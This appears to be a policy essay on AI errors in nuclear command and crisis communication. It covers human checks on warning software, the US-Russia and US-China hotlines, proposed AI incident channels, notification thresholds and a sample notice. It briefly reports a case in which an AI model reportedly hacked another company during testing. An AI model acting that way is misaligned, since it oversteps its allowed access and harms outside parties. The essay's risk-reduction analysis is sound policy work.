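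Rivals could also make such tests part of an agreement. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn that principle into operational safeguards. In September, Shanahan similarly hoped that an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi would start turning the 2024 statement into concrete measures.

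Perry World House gives two reasons to think such an agreement is possible. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years even if the models change quickly. And because much of the technology is commercial, some testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programs. The United States and China could, for example, each promise that warning crews will always have access to sensor data that no AI has processed. Neither could easily verify the other's promise, but each would have reason to keep its own, since a false alarm endangers the country that receives it as well as its rival.

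### Would the checks weaken deterrence?

The main objection to these safeguards is that a valid warning might arrive too late. Guerra describes the old "always/never" problem, in which nuclear forces must always work when a leader orders their use and never otherwise. Most safeguards against error make a response a little slower or less certain. An enemy who believed that American officers would spend several minutes debating the software's output might hope to destroy the missile silos before the president could act. Guerra also notes that verifying an AI system's data and reasoning takes time, which can cancel some of the speed the military bought it for.

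This is a serious objection, but it applies to fewer checks than it seems to. Militaries can measure error rates, train crews and test software years before a crisis. During a crisis, the warning team can report on time and keep checking. In Blair's timeline, the president hears a recommendation about six minutes after that report, and officers could use those minutes to compare sources without delaying anyone. If they found nothing wrong, the president would have better evidence without having waited longer for it.

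A two-minute check after the briefing would cut the president's seven minutes to five, or push the launch closer to the arrival of the first warheads. Designers should therefore schedule checks early and decide beforehand what happens if one is unfinished. The safest rule would be to tell the president that the check is unfinished, rather than treat silence as confirmation.

Deterrence also doesn't depend on launching within half an hour. An enemy who exploited a delay might destroy the silos but would still face devastating retaliation from American submarines. The United States would lose some weapons and options, but it would be less likely to start a nuclear war because of a software fault. That seems a good trade.

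The objection is stronger when missiles might arrive in fifteen minutes, because by Blair's figures the existing procedure already takes that long without any deliberation. No interface can create time for five checks. Leaders would have to choose between launching on evidence they haven't examined and waiting to see whether the attack is real. The objection is also stronger for countries with small arsenals that an enemy might destroy in a first strike. For them, weapons that can survive an attack may do more for human control than any improvement to the software, because leaders who can wait to respond have time to check the warning.

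## How crisis hotlines work and why calls go unanswered

A leader who doubts a warning can also ask the rival about it over a hotline, a standing communication link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. A government can use the same link to explain a military move before the other side misreads it. An explanation could help even if the other side only half believes it. In the earlier feedback model, with both response strengths at 0.9, a 10-unit error eventually raises A's alert to 53 units. If A explains the mistake at the start and B halves its response strength, A's alert settles at about 17 units.

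The United States has crisis hotlines with both Russia and China. The hotlines with Russia have mostly kept working even when relations were bad, but calls to China have repeatedly gone unanswered when the United States tried to use them.

### The lines to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in translation. That December, as *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts, the United States proposed communications links between major capitals at an international disarmament conference. The Washington-Moscow hotline opened in August 1963.

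The Washington-Moscow hotline, often pictured as a red telephone, has always carried text. Each side types messages in its own language, and the other side translates them. Text is slower than speech, but it leaves a record and gives leaders time to think about a reply. On the American side, a duty team at the Pentagon receives each message, translates it and forwards it to the White House, but can't answer for the president. The two sides exchange test messages every hour, so each would soon notice a fault. Satellite links and computers have replaced the original cable and teleprinters.

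The hotline's current condition is hard to confirm. In November 2024, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. He may have meant only that the presidents had nothing to discuss.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, do more routine work. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Watch officers at each end send standard notices, mostly about missile launches and exercises, and pass incoming ones to the offices that need them, but they don't negotiate. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a State Department official directs the American centre and a senior military officer is the deputy.

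A standard notice doesn't need a reply, so it is much harder for bad relations to block. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia had sent the United States an automatic notice 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a warning through the nuclear risk reduction channels. Without that warning, American officers would have had to identify an unfamiliar Russian missile in flight during a war. The nuclear risk reduction centres lost much of their traffic when Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The agreement on launch notices is separate and isn't tied to that expiry date.

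These notices may become more useful as launches multiply. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that a growing number of countries and private companies are launching missiles and space rockets, any of which someone could mistake for the start of an attack. But a notice has to reach the people watching the radar, and the Russian crews never saw the one Norway sent in 1995.

### The lines to Beijing

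The leaders' hotline between Washington and Beijing dates from 1998 and carries voice calls. Staff on each side normally arrange a call, and the leaders then talk through interpreters. The Defense Telephone Link, which opened in 2008, connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry in a similar way.

According to Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. It is unclear whether the two ministries could waive this in an emergency. If they couldn't, the link would be nearly useless in a fast crisis. At two hours per exchange, the two sides could exchange alerts 24 times in those 48 hours. In the feedback model with both response strengths at 1, a 10-unit error would grow to 250 units before the call.

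| Link | Who is at each end | Form and speed | What happens next | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Duty teams serving the two leaders | Text, sent within minutes but slower to translate and answer | Leaders and advisers draft a reply | Unclear |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US State Department and Russian defence ministry | Standard notices, sent within minutes | Watch officers pass the notice on, and no reply is necessary | Carried a launch notice in November 2024 |
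| US-China leaders' hotline | The two leaders' offices | Voice call, usually by arrangement | Leaders talk through interpreters | In place, with no recent public record of crisis use |
| Defense Telephone Link | Pentagon and Chinese defence ministry | Voice call, reportedly with 48 hours' notice | Senior defence officials talk | In place, but China has left it dormant in crises |

None of these links is fast enough for a conversation during a missile warning. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first crisis message over the Moscow hotline in June 1967, President Johnson's reply took about an hour. In Blair's timeline, a president has at most seven minutes to decide after the first briefing. A rival that had launched a missile by accident might get a short warning through in time, but the other side would have little chance to question it. Hotlines are better suited to errors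 that unfold more slowly, such as a false assessment that has led one side to disperse its bombers.

### What the 1971 agreement requires

The United States and the Soviet Union made some crisis messages compulsory in September 1971. Under the treaty text in CVCE's *Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on measures*, each country must notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, but only if either event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Each must also give advance notice of any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

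According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the treaty also requires each country to immediately report any accident, unauthorised act or other unexplained event that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each country must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, but it can choose whether to send or request information.

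This wording fits some false alarms better than others. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 appeared as an unidentified object on a Russian warning radar, so Russia arguably had a duty to tell the United States about it. In 1979, the American sensors detected nothing, and the false attack came from a training tape. The drafters probably would not have called that interference, because the fault was inside the system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the alarm after it became public. The wording would fit even less well if software produced an intelligence summary describing a missile dispersal that never happened, because no warning system would have detected anything.

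The duty is also hard for a government to meet when it fears an attack. Officers who think an unidentified object may be an American missile would have to tell Washington what their radar could see, and perhaps reveal that they were preparing to respond. The country that detects the object also judges whether it creates a risk of war, so the other side can rarely prove a violation. The Soviet Union kept the false alarm of September 1983 secret for years.

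The agreement almost certainly still binds the United States and Russia, because it has no end date, Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, and neither country appears to have announced a withdrawal. The preamble of the 1988 agreement on launch notices, reproduced by FAS (1988), reaffirms the 1971 duties. France and Britain made similar agreements with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan signed one in 2007. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States. If American officers had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake, the 1971 agreement would not have required anyone to explain.

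### Unanswered calls since 1999

The best historical parallel to an AI targeting error is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, and that their maps and databases didn't show the embassy at its current address. Many people in China believed the attack was deliberate. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. President Jiang Zemin took President Clinton's call on 14 May, about a week after the bombing.

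On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American calls again went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room the few times the United States had used it.

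The defence link did no better. It went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China didn't formally suspend it, but Karson and Koh think China made it effectively unusable by cancelling several other military dialogues in retaliation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

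The US and Chinese militaries resumed regular contact in late 2023, but it remained fragile. On 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported the first breakdown in a year.

Most of this record comes from American officials or researchers who rely on them, so the Chinese side of each episode is less clear. An "unanswered" call may also mean different things, from a phone nobody picked up to a leader who declined to talk.

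### Broken lines, missing authority and deliberate silence

A caller who gets no answer usually can't tell why, but the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest cause is a technical failure. In the Moscow hotline's early years, a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland each cut the cable. Spare routes and hourly tests largely solved that problem.

A second possibility is that the line works but the person answering it has no authority to respond. A Chinese duty officer might need permission from the top leadership before saying anything to an American, and the leaders might take hours to agree on what had happened. This may partly explain the silence in 2001, though the public evidence doesn't establish it. Better equipment wouldn't help, because the officer would still need advance permission to confirm that a message had arrived, answer basic factual questions and say when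 a fuller reply would follow.

China deliberately left calls unanswered in 2022 and 2023 to show displeasure. Some Chinese officials also object to crisis links in general. They compare a reliable hotline to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it would make American crews feel safer operating close to China. This argument holds only while both governments correctly understand what is happening. After a software error, China would have as much reason as the United States to want the facts.

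| Cause of the silence | Example | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment fails | Cable cuts on the Moscow hotline in the 1960s | Spare routes and frequent tests |
| Nobody has permission to reply | Possibly the collision of 2001 | Advance authority for duty officers to acknowledge messages and give basic facts |
| A government refuses to talk | The balloon incident of 2023 | Written notices that need no reply, and a promise to keep the link open during disputes |

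Silence on a hotline is more worrying when the line has a record of being answered. Suppose A's leaders see a 10 per cent chance that B is planning an attack, and then B stops answering. On a well-tested line, B might fall silent 50 per cent of the time if it were planning an attack and 1 per cent of the time if it weren't. Silence would then raise the estimate to 85 per cent. If B ignored 90 per cent of calls before an attack but also 70 per cent in any serious dispute, silence would raise it only to 12.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that Washington should treat another unanswered call to Beijing as weak evidence of an attack, and that a broken line to Moscow could be dangerous because that line is normally reliable. This is a good reason to have a backup for the Moscow line.

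### CATALINK

The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed backup. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, came up with the idea, and experts from industry, government and universities developed it at a workshop in October 2019. Its designers wanted a link that leaders could use if satellites, power supplies and the internet failed, or if they no longer trusted the people running their normal communications.

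Each leader would have a small, tough computer called a Puck. It would do little except encrypt and send short text messages, perhaps with images or voice. Its designers compare it to a two-way pager. They kept it simple because a device with fewer parts has fewer places for a fault or a hidden back door. Its software and chip designs would be public, so that Russian or Chinese engineers could inspect them without trusting an American company.

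The Pucks would connect through a network of relays called ROCCS (Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System). The network would have several routes for carrying a message, so losing one would not cut the link. Each Puck would also have to confirm that the right person was using it, which matters more now that software can imitate a leader's voice.

Unlike a traditional hotline, CATALINK could connect many countries. That would help in a crisis involving several nuclear powers, because one government could explain a troop movement to all of them at once. It could also connect rivals that have no hotline. The Nautilus Institute proposes using it alongside existing hotlines.

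CATALINK is less useful in the crises that seem most likely after an AI error. The Nautilus Institute lists seven possible states of the communications system and considers a link like CATALINK necessary in the four where normal communications have degraded badly or leaders have lost trust in those who control them. But an AI system could produce a false assessment while every phone was working. Phones were working during the embassy bombing, the aircraft collision and the balloon incident, and the other leader could have ignored a Puck just as easily.

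The design also depends on cooperation between governments that distrust each other. Officials may be reluctant to rely on equipment that another country or a private group helped build, even if they can inspect it. As of 2020, the next step was to build a prototype, and no nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted the system since.

### The memorandum of 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The two governments also agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents.

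The memorandum doesn't appear to have been signed by early December. Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) relays an American statement that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later. Neither account mentions a signing.

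The delay may come from the American side. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), in the Russian magazine *Profile*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks. That report, which relied on unnamed sources, also said that negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

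Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention hotlines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, which would be an obvious occasion for signing.

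Working-level contact between the Chinese and US militaries is at least better than in 2022, when China cancelled a round of maritime safety talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes three days of talks in the same series, ending on 20 November, in which naval officers reviewed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

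Signing the new memorandum would be welcome, but it might not prevent unanswered calls. In 2015 the two countries finished an annex on crisis communications that covered the use of the Defense Telephone Link, yet calls still went unanswered in 2022 and 2023. The new memorandum would be more useful if it set a time limit for acknowledging a message, named the officers who could do so and kept the link open during any suspension of military talks. None of its terms are public.

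### Have hotlines calmed crises?

No published study appears to have measured whether hotlines help prevent war. Such a study would be hard to design because governments tend to use hotlines in their worst crises, so a simple comparison could make hotlines look harmful. Countries that agree to build one may also already be more anxious to avoid war, which could make hotlines look more effective than they are. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases.

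During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, the hotline carried both reassurance and threats. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, close to the fighting and to Soviet ships. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This was close to an ideal use of a hotline, because the message explained an ambiguous military movement before Moscow had to guess its purpose, though nobody can know how Moscow would have reacted without it.

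Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria. Johnson's advisers answered calmly over the hotline, but Johnson also ordered the American fleet in the Mediterranean to move closer to Syria. The fighting stopped that day. The hotline let each government state its position quickly, including the Soviet threat.

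The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 tested the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. After India's first strikes, the Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain their limited purpose to his Pakistani counterpart. By his account, Pakistan brusquely rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director called him, and they agreed to stop firing that day. American and other diplomats had by then been pressing both governments for a ceasefire, so the call may have settled the details of a decision the governments had already made.

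## Telling a rival that an AI system made a mistake

A hotline helps only if a government uses it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two armies had a hotline, but by Pakistan's account India didn't use it to report the accident. India first acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan's military had publicly described the flight. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because something about the launch looked wrong.

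A government whose AI system had led it to make a dangerous military move would have to explain much the same thing, and might know less about what had gone wrong. An incident notification is a message sent promptly to tell another state that a dangerous event has occurred and what the sender knows about it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for such messages about AI, but they have not published rules for using it.

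### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments reached the agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington, and each published its own text. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

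Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its SI models. That wording might matter, because it fits an autonomous agent from a leading laboratory better than it fits a simple program that merges radar tracks, and an error in the radar program could be more likely to frighten a nuclear rival.

The Chinese text mentions the planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately, after the eight numbered items. On paper, AI incidents and military crises therefore fall under different arrangements, although an AI error that sends bombers into the air would be both an AI incident and a military crisis.

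It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as announcing that the dialogue had begun. He may have meant only the September agreement or the AI talks that the two teams held just before the summit, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Six days after his remark, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due and had no announced date. Gilad Abiri's 24 November column for the Chinese news site Caixin also described them as set for that month. There appears to be no public account of a session.

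Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be broader than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to report a mistake. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates that the leaders differed on regulation. This disagreement shouldn't block a notification channel, which needs no common regulation.

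EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had noted the uncertainty about qualifying incidents right after the summit. EconoTimes also summarises a 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, LaRoche warns, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. That seems right, because even if both governments staffed a desk around the clock, they could still get into trouble if one was waiting for notice of something the other thought too minor to report.

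### A civilian channel for accidents

In the most detailed proposals, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh recommend a channel between the United States and China that carries only technical facts about urgent AI incidents. It would be voluntary, so neither country would take on an enforceable duty. Officials would also exchange routine messages over it between emergencies to learn each other's forms and terms and find any faults in the link. American officials may worry that China would demand concessions for taking part. Karson and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally exposed to AI accidents.

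One proposal would put the channel in civilian agencies because military contacts may be especially sensitive to political quarrels. In one version, the State Department would lead for the United States, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI developers, would supply technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would be the counterpart, with help from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. A three-tier framework would determine when and how each side used the channel. It draws on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

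This design suits accidents with commercial AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. If a similar agent got into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect an American cyberattack, and specialists at CAISI could help explain what the agent was and how to stop it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies first and developing fuller crisis procedures later.

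The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also proposed an "AI red phone" and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase that Chinese state television had used. But the center wants that definition for deciding when to slow AI development, and the threshold for warning a rival about a mistake needs to be much lower.

### Where a military error would fall

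The civilian design is poorly suited to military errors. Karson and Koh would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. If faulty software led the United States to send bombers towards China, American officials would know that the cause was a malfunction, which the channel covers. But Chinese officers would see another state's bombers approaching, which looks both adversarial and easy to attribute. Whether the notice belongs in the channel would then depend on whether a malfunction sent the bombers, which is what the United States would be trying to establish.

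The proposed definition of an incident also causes difficulty because it covers only events that endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. An invented sentence in an intelligence summary doesn't do that by itself, since the danger comes from how people react to it. The false report about the Chinese ship probably wouldn't have qualified even when American aircraft were in the air.

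A civilian channel might also be slow. Officers at an American command would have to tell the State Department, which would tell the Chinese foreign ministry. That ministry has no authority over China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so it would have to pass the message on again. If each of the three steps took 20 minutes, the Chinese officers tracking the bombers would wait an hour for an explanation.

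China has let military contacts lapse during political disputes, so using only military links would give up the main advantage of a civilian channel, which is that it is more likely to stay open. The simplest remedy is to send the same notice through both channels. The receiver could also agree in advance to accept any notice in which the sender calls an event an accident, without conceding that it was one.

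A later proposal from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, goes some way towards this. It recommends a standing dialogue, with military and civilian members, to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It also recommends adapting the existing defence links to handle military AI. Nothing public indicates that the two militaries have begun this work. Neither China's defence ministry nor the American account relayed by Newsroom America mentioned AI when describing the crisis communication talks of early November.

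### The naval accord of 1972

Rival militaries have dealt with accidents together before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and prohibited simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It also required several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. The navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

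Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on this accord, in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. It would mainly cover uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and one aim was to reduce doubt about how far people intended a machine's actions. If a drone boat swerves towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain can't tell whether the boat is obeying an order or malfunctioning, and it has no crew to ask.

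The main advantage of the naval model is that its rules cover behaviour both sides can see. Neither navy had to reveal how its ships worked, and a similar agreement on drones could let each side keep its software secret. The annual reviews may have been as valuable as the rules, because they gave officers a regular chance to discuss mistakes as a professional matter.

The model is less useful for errors in decision-support software. A bomber that takes off because of a false assessment has a human crew and may fly safely, so no rule about safe distances would apply. The rival needs to know why it took off. The accord also couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea on purpose because the Soviet Union considered the Americans to be in its territorial waters.

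The United States and China already hold naval talks of this kind under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which Godek and Elmgren take as a model for their dialogue. Global Times reported that officers at the November 2026 session in Shanghai agreed on topics for their 2027 working group. Adding drones and AI errors to a later agenda would be a modest step and would not require a new treaty.

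### Deciding what to report

If the threshold for a notice is too low, notices about routine faults will obscure the important ones, and militaries will refuse to reveal so much. But if the threshold is as high as the 1971 agreement's, which requires a risk of nuclear war, a government doesn't have to explain anything until it admits that such a risk exists.

A better threshold might depend on what the rival can see. Each government could promise to notify the other when it suspects that an AI error contributed to a military move or cyber operation that the other side may have noticed and could reasonably take for hostile. The word "suspects" lets officers send the notice before they finish investigating, and "contributed" avoids a long argument about whether the software or the person using it was to blame. Governments would not have to disclose errors that had no effect the rival could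 have noticed.

| Event | Would it require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A model invents a missile movement, and an analyst deletes the claim | No, because the rival saw nothing |
| The same claim leads a commander to disperse bombers | Yes |
| Software mislabels a radar that also serves a nuclear warning system, and strike aircraft take off before planners cancel | Yes |
| A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo, and a boarding party sets out | Yes, once aircraft or boats approach the ship |
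| A company's AI agent breaks into a foreign power network | Yes, mainly through the civilian channel |

This rule requires judgment, since a government can't always know what its rival has noticed. When in doubt, it should probably send the notice, because a rival that had missed the event would learn only about a move that was already ending. Frequent minor notices would also make each one less embarrassing. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Notices about small drone accidents would fit that description and be good practice.

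### From discovery to closure

A notification procedure has to work even when the people who understand the error are busy correcting it. The timetable below is an illustration, and no government has adopted it.

| Step | Time after discovery | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 minutes | An officer finds evidence that an AI error contributed to a visible move |
| Authority | 5 minutes | The senior duty officer approves a standard notice, using permission that the country's leader gave in advance |
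| First message | 10 minutes | The sender describes the move and the suspected error through the military and civilian links |
| Acknowledgement | 15 minutes | The receiver's duty officer confirms that the message has reached the people watching the sender's forces |
| Visible restraint | As soon as it is safe | The sender stops or reverses the move where the receiver can see it |
| Updates | Every hour, or sooner | The sender corrects earlier statements and reports progress, or reports that nothing has changed |
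| Closure | After forces return to normal | Both sides confirm that the event is over and set a date for a review |

Authorising the notice is probably the hardest step. Leaders will hesitate to let an officer admit a mistake to a nuclear rival, but a notice that waits for a meeting of ministers could arrive hours late. A fixed form would limit the danger by allowing the officer to report a suspected error and what the forces were doing, but not to apologise, accept liability or make promises about policy. A second officer should check the facts, since a notice that wrongly blamed an AI error for a justified alert could confuse both sides.

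The acknowledgement should mean only that the right people have received the message. If it also meant that the receiver accepted the explanation, nobody in Beijing or Washington could send it within five minutes. The sender shouldn't wait for the acknowledgement before recalling forces, because a state can correct its own mistake without anyone's permission.

Ending the incident has to include returning the receiver's forces to normal, because both sides' alerts can outlast the original error, as in the earlier feedback model. The governments could agree to return to normal in stages and announce each one. They could discuss the causes in a review some weeks later, once engineers have found them.

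### A first message

The first notice should be short enough to translate quickly. Suppose an American intelligence summary has wrongly reported that Chinese missile launchers were leaving their bases, and a commander has dispersed bombers as a precaution. The message might be:

> This is notice 1, sent at 14:20 GMT. At 13:50 GMT, eight American bombers began leaving Andersen Air Force Base. We based the order on an assessment that we now believe was wrong. An automated system contributed to the error. The bombers have no orders to attack. We have not established what caused the error or whether other units acted on the same assessment. We ordered the bombers back at 14:14 GMT and expect all of them to land by 16:00. We have told our commanders not to act on the assessment. We will write again by 15:20, even if nothing has changed. Please confirm that your military command has received this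 notice.

The message reveals little. China's radars and satellites could probably detect eight bombers anyway, and the message leaves out what the assessment was about, which system made the error and where its data came from. It reveals that American commanders use automated assessments, but Strategic Command has already said so publicly.

Leaving the cause open matters as much as protecting secrets. India first blamed a technical malfunction for its 2022 missile launch, but its inquiry later blamed officers who had not followed procedure. A sender that gives a confident explanation after ten minutes may have to withdraw it a day later, and the rival would then wonder what else in the message was wrong.

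The statement that the bombers have no orders to attack is the riskiest line. The sending officer must check it with the bombers' command before sending it, since a false assurance would be worse than none. The promised landing time is almost as risky, because the receiver will check whether the bombers land on time.

### Why should the rival believe it?

An attacker could send exactly the same message to delay a response. Suppose, as an illustration, that the receiver sees a 30 per cent chance that an attack is coming. An honest state that had made an error would say so 95 per cent of the time. An attacker would use the same excuse 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after the message is:

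(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = about 27 per cent

The message barely changes the estimate because honest states and attackers would both probably send it. A recall of the forces is much better evidence. If honest states recall their forces 90 per cent of the time and attackers only 5 per cent, a recall alone cuts the estimate from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. The table compares these signals with others, each starting from 30 per cent.

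| What the receiver observes | How often an honest state would do this | How often an attacker would | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message blaming an error | 95% | 80% | 27% |
| No message | 5% | 20% | 63% |
| Details of the forces' positions that turn out to be correct | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| A recall of the forces | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| No recall | 10% | 95% | 80% |

On these figures, not receiving the message more than doubles the estimate, even though receiving it seems almost worthless. As with an unanswered hotline, silence is this alarming only if honest states nearly always send notices, which they don't today.

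The receiver also learns from the message what to look for. An officer who sees bombers turn around might think they are taking up new positions. An officer who has read the message knows when the bombers should land and can check whether they do. If the receiver's leaders can safely wait until then, the message has worked, even though they still think an attack is almost as likely as before.

A recall is convincing only if an attacker would need the recalled forces. Suppose the receiver thinks the bombers might be a decoy for a submarine attack, and that an attacker would therefore recall them 40 per cent of the time. The recall would then cut the receiver's estimate of the chance of an attack only to 16 per cent. The sender could be more convincing by also pausing other activity the receiver can observe, such as the movement of mobile missile launchers.

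Some honest states cannot recall their forces quickly. A submarine may be out of contact, and an aircraft may need to refuel before returning. If the receiver takes a missed deadline as a refusal, the estimate in this example rises to 80 per cent. The sender should therefore promise only what it can do and explain any delay before the deadline passes.

### False excuses, embarrassment and secrets

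Governments have often claimed that deliberate acts were accidents. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said it was a weather research aircraft that had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month.

China's explanation for its balloon over the United States in 2023 shows how a lie can discredit a true statement made alongside it. China said that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that wind had blown it off course. The United States had good evidence that it was a surveillance balloon and dismissed the explanation. General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later suggested that high winds had carried it over the United States. China might have been more persuasive if it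 had explained the route and said nothing about the balloon's purpose.

Blaming AI could become an especially convenient excuse. A broken missile part can be photographed, but a language model can give a bad answer once and a good one the next time, with nothing visibly wrong. A state could send bombers close to a rival to test its reactions, then blame the software. If attackers used the excuse as often as honest states, the message in the earlier example would leave the estimate at 30 per cent.

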